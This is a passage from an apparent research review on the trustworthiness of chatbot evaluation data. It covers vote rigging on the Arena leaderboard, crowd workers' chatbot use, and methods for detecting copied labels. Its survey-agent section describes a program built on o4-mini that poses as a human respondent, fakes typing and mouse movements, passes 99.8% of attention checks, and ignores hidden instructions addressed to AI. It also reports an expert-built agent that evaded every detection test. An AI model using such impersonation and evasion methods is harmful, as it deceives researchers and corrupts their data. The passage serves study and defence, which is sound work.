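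Arena hides the models' names until people have voted, which makes cheating harder but doesn't prevent it. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) points out that a developer can work out whether an answer came from its own model. A larger obstacle is that only about 1% of contests involve any given model, so a cheater would have to go through about 30,000 contests to cast 300 votes for it.

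Min and colleagues found that a cheat can also use the other 99% of contests, in which the cheat's own model doesn't appear. The models' scores depend on one another, so a vote against a close rival in those contests still lowers that rival's score. This is why hundreds of votes are enough to raise the cheat's model in the ranking.

In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, all three models tested moved more than four places in the ranking when 10% of votes were dishonest. Careless voters can do similar damage. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) cites a case study in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places. Models that are nearly tied can also change order by chance.

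*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* found, without adding any false votes, that removing 0.003% of the votes, or about one in 33,000, could change which models ranked highest. The removed votes have to be the ones that most affect the ranking, so removing the same number at random might not have the same effect. Even if every voter was honest, a site therefore shouldn't present a narrow lead as a real difference between two models.

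Developers can also gain an advantage without dishonest votes. The same paper cites research on private testing, in which large companies try several versions of a model on Arena and publish only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions and luck typically shifts each score by five points. The highest score will be about eight points too high on average.

*Leaderboard Hacking* adds two methods, which rely on choosing the questions and submitting extra models. An extra competitor can change which one ranks first. In the earlier voting example, A beats B when only those two compete, but B has the highest average share of wins once C joins.

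### How Arena's operators responded

Arena's operators have known about vote rigging since at least August 2024, when researchers told them about it and then worked with them on defences (*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, 2025). In December 2024, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* still criticised a lack of quality controls, such as user verification or attention checks.

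An attention check catches a visitor who clicks without reading, but it would miss a cheat who votes for one company's model, because they have to read the answers carefully to recognise it. Verifying users makes each extra account more expensive, which matters more against somebody who needs hundreds of votes. Neither control would prevent a company from submitting several models and publishing the best score. *Leaderboard Hacking* concludes that even an impartial site remains open to the methods the paper describes as long as the site relies on the Bradley–Terry model.

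All of these studies measure what a cheat could achieve. The 2025 work on defences ran entirely in a controlled environment, not on the real site, and Min and colleagues worked with historical votes. None of this is evidence that a developer has rigged Arena's ranking. As with strategic labels, the votes alone aren't enough to tell whether this has happened. Records of which accounts voted, how often and from where would be more useful, and the operators are in the best position to examine them.

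## Tests of methods for detecting careless and AI-written labels

A company that dismisses 200 annotators for using chatbots doesn't know how many others it missed. Researchers have estimated the rate of chatbot use more accurately by recording what online workers do while they answer. They have also tested detectors on answers whose origin they knew, usually because they had produced the answers themselves.

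### How often online workers use chatbots

The best-known early estimate of how many crowd workers use language models dates from 2023, when Veselovsky and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarise texts. Using a text classifier and keystroke records, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model, as reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Chatbots are good at summarising, so workers had more reason to use them for this task than for most others. The same group later found that blocking copy and paste and showing the text as an image each reduced chatbot use but did not end it.

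The newest estimate is far lower, at 1% of submissions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) covers 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least once a week and had donated their chat histories. The researchers matched the chats by time with the workers' Prolific records, then had a language model judge whether ChatGPT had supplied any part of an answer. They found such help in 7,100 of 712,930 submissions, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

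Workers sent ChatGPT a message of any kind during only 1.76% of submissions, so misjudging some chats can't have made the measured rate of ChatGPT use much too low. But missing data might have hidden much more chatbot use. Three quarters of the workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers didn't have, and only about 27% of eligible people donated their ChatGPT history.

ChatGPT use also varied widely around the average. At some point, 68% of the workers had used it on a study, but 21 workers accounted for 64% of the cases, or about 217 submissions each, compared with six or seven for everyone else.

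Workers admit to less AI use than this. Of the 504 people whom Sehgal and colleagues asked directly in a separate survey, 11% said they had ever used AI to help with a Prolific study. Another 1,996 people took part in a list experiment, which conceals individual answers. Each person read two lists of statements, one of which included the statement about AI, and reported only how many on each list were true. The amount by which the AI statement raises the average count is an estimate of the share of people who have used AI. That estimate was 14%, too close to 11% to show that anonymity made people more candid. But 63% of workers in a follow-up to this survey used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of them had used it on a study, the same share as among the donors, the true figure would be at least 43%.

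Apparent use of language models can differ greatly between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, and flagged 4 of 50 participants on Prolific (8%) and 41 of 49 on Mechanical Turk (84%). They flagged anyone who seemed to have used a language model for at least one written answer, even just to tidy the grammar. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

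None of these figures gives the rate among contractors who train chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI assistance on longer and better-paid submissions, which suggests that 1% is too low for commercial labelling. Asking subjective questions did not prevent AI use, since 55% of assisted submissions included AI help with an attitude, preference, evaluation or other personal response. Researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 that violated a clear ban on AI and had received a payment decision.

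### A program that passes attention checks

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that takes the whole survey itself, unlike the workers above, who were people consulting a chatbot. One part of the program reads each page and converts any pictures or video to text. The language model o4-mini then receives the question, an invented identity with an age, income, education and home state, and its own earlier answers. The first part then enters the reply with plausible reading times and mouse movements, making and correcting typing mistakes. The program uses a single prompt of about 500 words, with no advice on particular questions.

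Westwood ran each main test 300 times, giving the program a new identity each time. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also adjusted its apparent knowledge to fit its identity, naming 95.5% of American state capitals correctly as a postgraduate but only 30% as someone who had left school early.

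A coherent, attentive answer is therefore no longer good evidence that a person gave it. Whether such programs are common is a separate question. In a letter, ResearchDMR objects that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a platform that checks identities, devices and behaviour over time.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for AI agents answering surveys on seven platforms. They first gave 12 candidate tests to 211 people in person and discarded those that people often failed or AI agents usually passed. The five best tests used typing patterns, questions that software answers too well, two kinds of hidden instruction that only software would read, and Google's reCAPTCHA. Every commercial AI agent given simple instructions failed at least one of the five, compared with 2.4% of the people.

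The share of respondents who failed at least one test ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, which has since stopped taking new customers. If every program fails and 2.4% of people do too, a 6% failure rate implies that 3.7% of respondents are programs. This estimate may be too high, because people at home can also fail by pasting text or looking things up. Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that fully automated respondents make up no more than 1% on most platforms.

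No agent working alone got past the tests when given an improved version of Westwood's prompt. But one expert who knew the tests and could practise on them built a program that the tests never detected. The program took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. That cost is reassuring for surveys but less so for expert labelling at $50 an hour, and it may fall.

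Prolific researcher Andrew Gordon told Retraction Watch that the company's own check for such programs caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*). With only 124 surveys from people, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 2.4%.

### Typing, timing and style

The most effective test looked for text that was entered too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes. On its own, it caught every agent working without human help except the one built with knowledge of the tests, and it flagged none of the 211 people. But Zhang, Walatka and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who only consult a chatbot.

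Xu and Malkin recorded copying and pasting to find those people. Nearly a third of participants copied or pasted at least once, often for innocent reasons, so doing it once is weak evidence of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted. Xu and Malkin's stricter rule flags people who copy at least ten words of the survey and paste at least ten words from elsewhere, or who paste something for every written question. They also counted anyone who admitted to using AI, but nobody on Prolific did.

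Response time was a poor guide to AI use. OpenAI's reviewers treat very fast work as a sign of it, but the people Xu and Malkin flagged took longer than the rest, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Van der Stigchel and colleagues used response times to argue that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets. *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* replied that unusual times don't imply bots. Van der Stigchel's team conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* that its evidence had been insufficient, but still considered the threat real.

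Frequent switching between browser tabs matched the copy-and-paste verdict for 79.9% of participants. This is only slightly better than flagging nobody, which would have matched the verdict for 77%, because only 46 of the 199 participants were suspected of copying and pasting.

Two human raters also judged the written answers. They cleared 11 participants who had been flagged from the records, and suspected six who had been cleared. The study had no confirmed cases of AI use to check the verdicts against, so these comparisons measure how far the methods agree, not their error rates.

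Software that classifies text by its style has not worked well on survey answers, which are usually short. Xu and Malkin cite one study that described automatic detectors as completely unusable for this purpose, and another with a more favorable conclusion, whose method requires long answers and a model adjusted to each question.

Attempts to prevent AI use had mixed results. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI used it by these measures, but only four had used it without the request, so the difference could be chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk cut suspected use from 84% to at least 27.5%, but 29% of participants then gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

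### Why a click reveals less than a sentence

Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, such as Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants. If the suspicions were right, AI users were about 53 times as likely as other participants to name a scientist. At that ratio, naming a scientist would raise the estimated probability that a participant used AI from 10% to 86%.

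A choice between A and B provides much less evidence than the dinner question. Suppose careful annotators agree with a chatbot on 70% of pairs, while those who copy it always agree. A copier is then only 1.4 times as likely as a careful annotator to match the chatbot on a given pair, so one match raises the probability of copying from 10% to 14%. The collector would need 11 matches in a row to get as much evidence as the dinner question gave. The collector must also guess which chatbot the annotator used, and an honest person with the chatbot's tastes would look exactly like a copier.

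When annotators answer by clicking, there is also no typing to analyse. Prolific's check for chatbot-assisted answers covers only open-ended questions, but 53% of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers. Asking annotators to explain each choice would produce text to check, but *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* points out that chatbots have undermined this once-standard safeguard.

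### Inferring reliability from agreement

The alternative is to look at the pattern of choices across many annotators. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979. It assumes each item has an unknown true answer, and estimates these answers and each annotator's error rate together.

Suppose Clara, Dev and Ella each label the same 100 pairs:

| Who disagreed with the other two | Number of pairs |
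|---|---|
| Nobody | 47 |
| Clara | 11 |
| Dev | 21 |
| Ella | 21 |

The method can start by taking the majority as correct, which makes Clara 89% accurate and the others 79%. It then uses these figures to reconsider every pair. If Clara alone chose A, and A and B are equally likely to be right in general, the odds in favour of A are

(0.89 / 0.11) × (0.21 / 0.79) × (0.21 / 0.79) = 0.57

or a probability of 36%. The majority answer is still ahead, but it no longer counts as certain. The method now recalculates everyone's accuracy, giving Clara 36% of the credit for each of those pairs, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. Here they settle at 95% for Clara and 70% for Dev and Ella. Clara's answer then has a 78% chance of being right even when both of the others disagree with her.

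She earns this trust because Dev and Ella each agree with her on 68% of pairs but with each other on only 58%. If annotators' errors are independent, the person with whom everyone agrees most is probably the most accurate. (The full method gives each annotator a separate error rate for each true answer.)

Copying violates that assumption. If Dev and Ella take their labels from the same chatbot, they agree on every pair. The method then rates them as perfect and Clara as 68% accurate, so it ranks the only honest annotator last.

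### Agreement that a chatbot doesn't explain

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, address this by asking what annotators have in common beyond the chatbot's answer. Their method extends correlated agreement, the payment rule that subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The collector first has a chatbot label the same items, then sorts the items by the chatbot's answer and scores annotators within each group:

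score = (share of matches on the same item) − (share of matches on two different items with the same chatbot answer)

The final score averages the groups according to their size.

Take the example in which Clara and Dev rate replies as good or bad and a chatbot rates 55% of them good. Suppose their honest ratings fall out like this:

| | Chatbot says good | Chatbot says bad |
|---|---|---|
| Both say good | 60% | 16% |
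| They disagree | 30% | 30% |
| Both say bad | 10% | 54% |
| Matches on the same reply | 70% | 70% |
| Matches on different replies | 62.5% | 57.6% |
| Score | 0.075 | 0.124 |

Two people who rate replies honestly score about 0.10 on average. If they both copy the chatbot instead, they give every reply in a group the same rating. Their ratings then always match, whether the replies are shared or different, so they score zero. Under the original rule, they scored 0.495 for copying and 0.195 for rating honestly.

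Real chatbots give varying answers, and the collector may not know which one the cheats use. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested five models on real labels. When the collector and the cheats used the same model, human annotators still had more in common with each other than with the model, which the method requires to catch simple copying. When they used different models, the cheats' labels were often still substantially related to human ones. The method also offers no firm protection against someone who blends their own judgement with the chatbot's.

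To measure detection, the researchers replaced some annotators in real datasets with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. One dataset held 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies. The figures below give the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen original annotator above a randomly chosen cheat, so 50% is no better than guessing:

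| Method | Average | Level exceeded in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Dawid–Skene | 68% | 41% |
| Correlated agreement | 70% | 43% |
| Adjusted for the chatbot's answers | 85% | 77% |

The adjusted method had a much smaller lead on labels of toxic comments, with 91% against 89% for correlated agreement. Dawid–Skene often did better when nobody used a chatbot.

These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works, because the collector and the cheats both used GPT-4. But some of the original annotators may have been careless, which would make any method look worse. GPT-4 is also an old model, and the method relies on people agreeing about things the chatbot gets wrong. If a chatbot predicted people's shared judgements perfectly, the method would have nothing to measure.

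### When AI help improves labels

Some projects let annotators use AI. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested the effect on 410 people, who tagged quotations from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw a language model's suggested tags, either as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

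The suggestions saved no time. In the main dataset, annotators spent 54 seconds per quotation without them and 66 to 91 seconds with them, partly because they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions felt they understood the task better, and they accepted so many that the distribution of labels changed significantly. Failures on test questions did not change significantly, so they were still paying attention.

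Small shifts in individual answers can have a large effect on the final label. Schroeder and colleagues kept a tag if at least three of five annotators chose it. Suppose 40% of annotators would choose a tag unaided, and a third of the rest accept it when the model suggests it. The suggestion then raises the share who choose the tag to 60%, and the chance that the tag passes the vote from 32% to 68%. Schroeder and colleagues found that the model looks more accurate when researchers test it against labels made with its suggestions.

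Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Skywork-Reward-V2* for combining human and AI labelling. Under written rules, their annotators may consult search engines and chatbots when labelling a reference set of comparisons, but may not let a chatbot make the decision. Language models then label many more pairs, after seeing similar pairs that people have already judged. Over eight rounds, the process looks for pairs like those the current reward model gets wrong. A final automatic stage expands the collection to 26 million pairs.

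One of the resulting reward models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3% across seven tests. The best earlier open model listed averaged 73.8% and was almost nine times as large. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report further tests in which the human labels and the human-guided AI labels both mattered. But the dataset was also much larger and more varied than earlier ones, so the better reward model doesn't prove that each label matched what people would have chosen unaided.

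The two studies are compatible because they involve different kinds of question. If a comparison depends on whether a program works, the annotator can ask a chatbot to run it, so AI help adds information. If it depends on which themes matter in someone's account of their life, or which joke is funnier, the annotator has nothing to look up, and the AI's suggestion mostly replaces their judgement. The Skywork results fit this distinction. The same 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open score by 10.7 points on a test of correctness, but by 6.4 on a test of human preferences.

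Skywork's language models were given human judgements before labelling, whereas Schroeder and colleagues' annotators saw the model's answer before forming their own. A collector could get both unaided and AI-informed judgements by recording the annotator's choice first, then showing the AI's analysis and recording any change of mind.

### What undetected bad labels do to a trained model

In the experiment by Afsharrad and colleagues, making a quarter of the labels random lowered a reward model's accuracy by about four points. At the 1% rate on Prolific, random labels would therefore do almost no harm.

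This is only partly reassuring. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that gains on RewardBench, the test Afsharrad and colleagues used, often didn't carry over to seven newer tests. A small loss on RewardBench could therefore come with a larger or smaller one on other tests. Unlike random labels, copied labels push the model in a consistent direction, and there seems to be no comparable published test of their effect on a reward model.

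Research on surveys suggests that AI assistance can bias results in either direction. Sehgal and colleagues cite one simulation in which 10% AI assistance shrank an experimental effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, and another in which 4.4% assistance inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

Labels copied from a chatbot can even make a reward model look better. Suppose 90% of people prefer reply A, so two people agree 82% of the time. If 30% of annotators copy a chatbot that also prefers A, the share choosing A rises to 93% and agreement rises to 87%. A developer who set aside some of these labels to test the reward model would see more consistent labels and higher accuracy, even though the data contained less human judgement.

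### False accusations and honest dissent

Prolific's *Authenticity checks* reports that its test of written answers flags 0.6% of honest ones, and that 98.7% of the answers it flags are AI-assisted. The second figure depends on how common AI use is, and both can be true only if at least 31% of the answers in the company's test were AI-assisted. If only 1% of 10,000 real submissions were AI-assisted and the check caught all 100, it would also flag about 59 honest ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

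An honest worker's risk of being falsely flagged also grows with the number of answers checked. If errors are independent, someone who submits 100 checked answers has a 45% chance of at least one false flag. If the platform acts only after three flags, the chance that it wrongly acts against that worker is about 2%, and it would still catch people who use AI on hundreds of submissions. Waiting for three flags wouldn't help an honest worker who always drafts answers in another program, because that habit could trigger the check every time.

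Methods based on agreement can mistake sincere disagreement for carelessness. Dawid–Skene gives an annotator who sincerely disagrees with the majority on 30% of pairs roughly the same accuracy, 70%, as one who guesses on 60% of them. Repeating pairs would distinguish the two. The chatbot-adjusted score also misjudges honest people who share the chatbot's opinions, giving them scores close to zero. In simulations by Zhang, Pang and colleagues, some of the original annotators scored below the average cheater.

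Filters can also remove sincere opinions. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it was to complete surveys with AI. Those who failed the AI tests gave an average rating of 2.47, compared with 1.04 for those who passed. The researchers take this as evidence that AI responses distort survey results. After they removed the respondents who failed, Mechanical Turk's average no longer differed significantly from that of people tested in person. But people who use AI to complete surveys may really think it is acceptable, in which case the filter removed people who held that view.

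Filtering is more likely to be worth the risk of discarding honest votes when cheating is common. If 90% of people prefer A to B and 1% of annotators copy a chatbot that prefers B, the fitted gap falls only from 2.20 to 2.10. A filter that mistakes half of the honest B voters for cheats raises the gap to 2.89, an error seven times as large. But if 84% of annotators copy the chatbot, as may have happened in the Mechanical Turk survey, B wins with 85% of the labels, and even a filter that discards some honest votes for B would improve the result.
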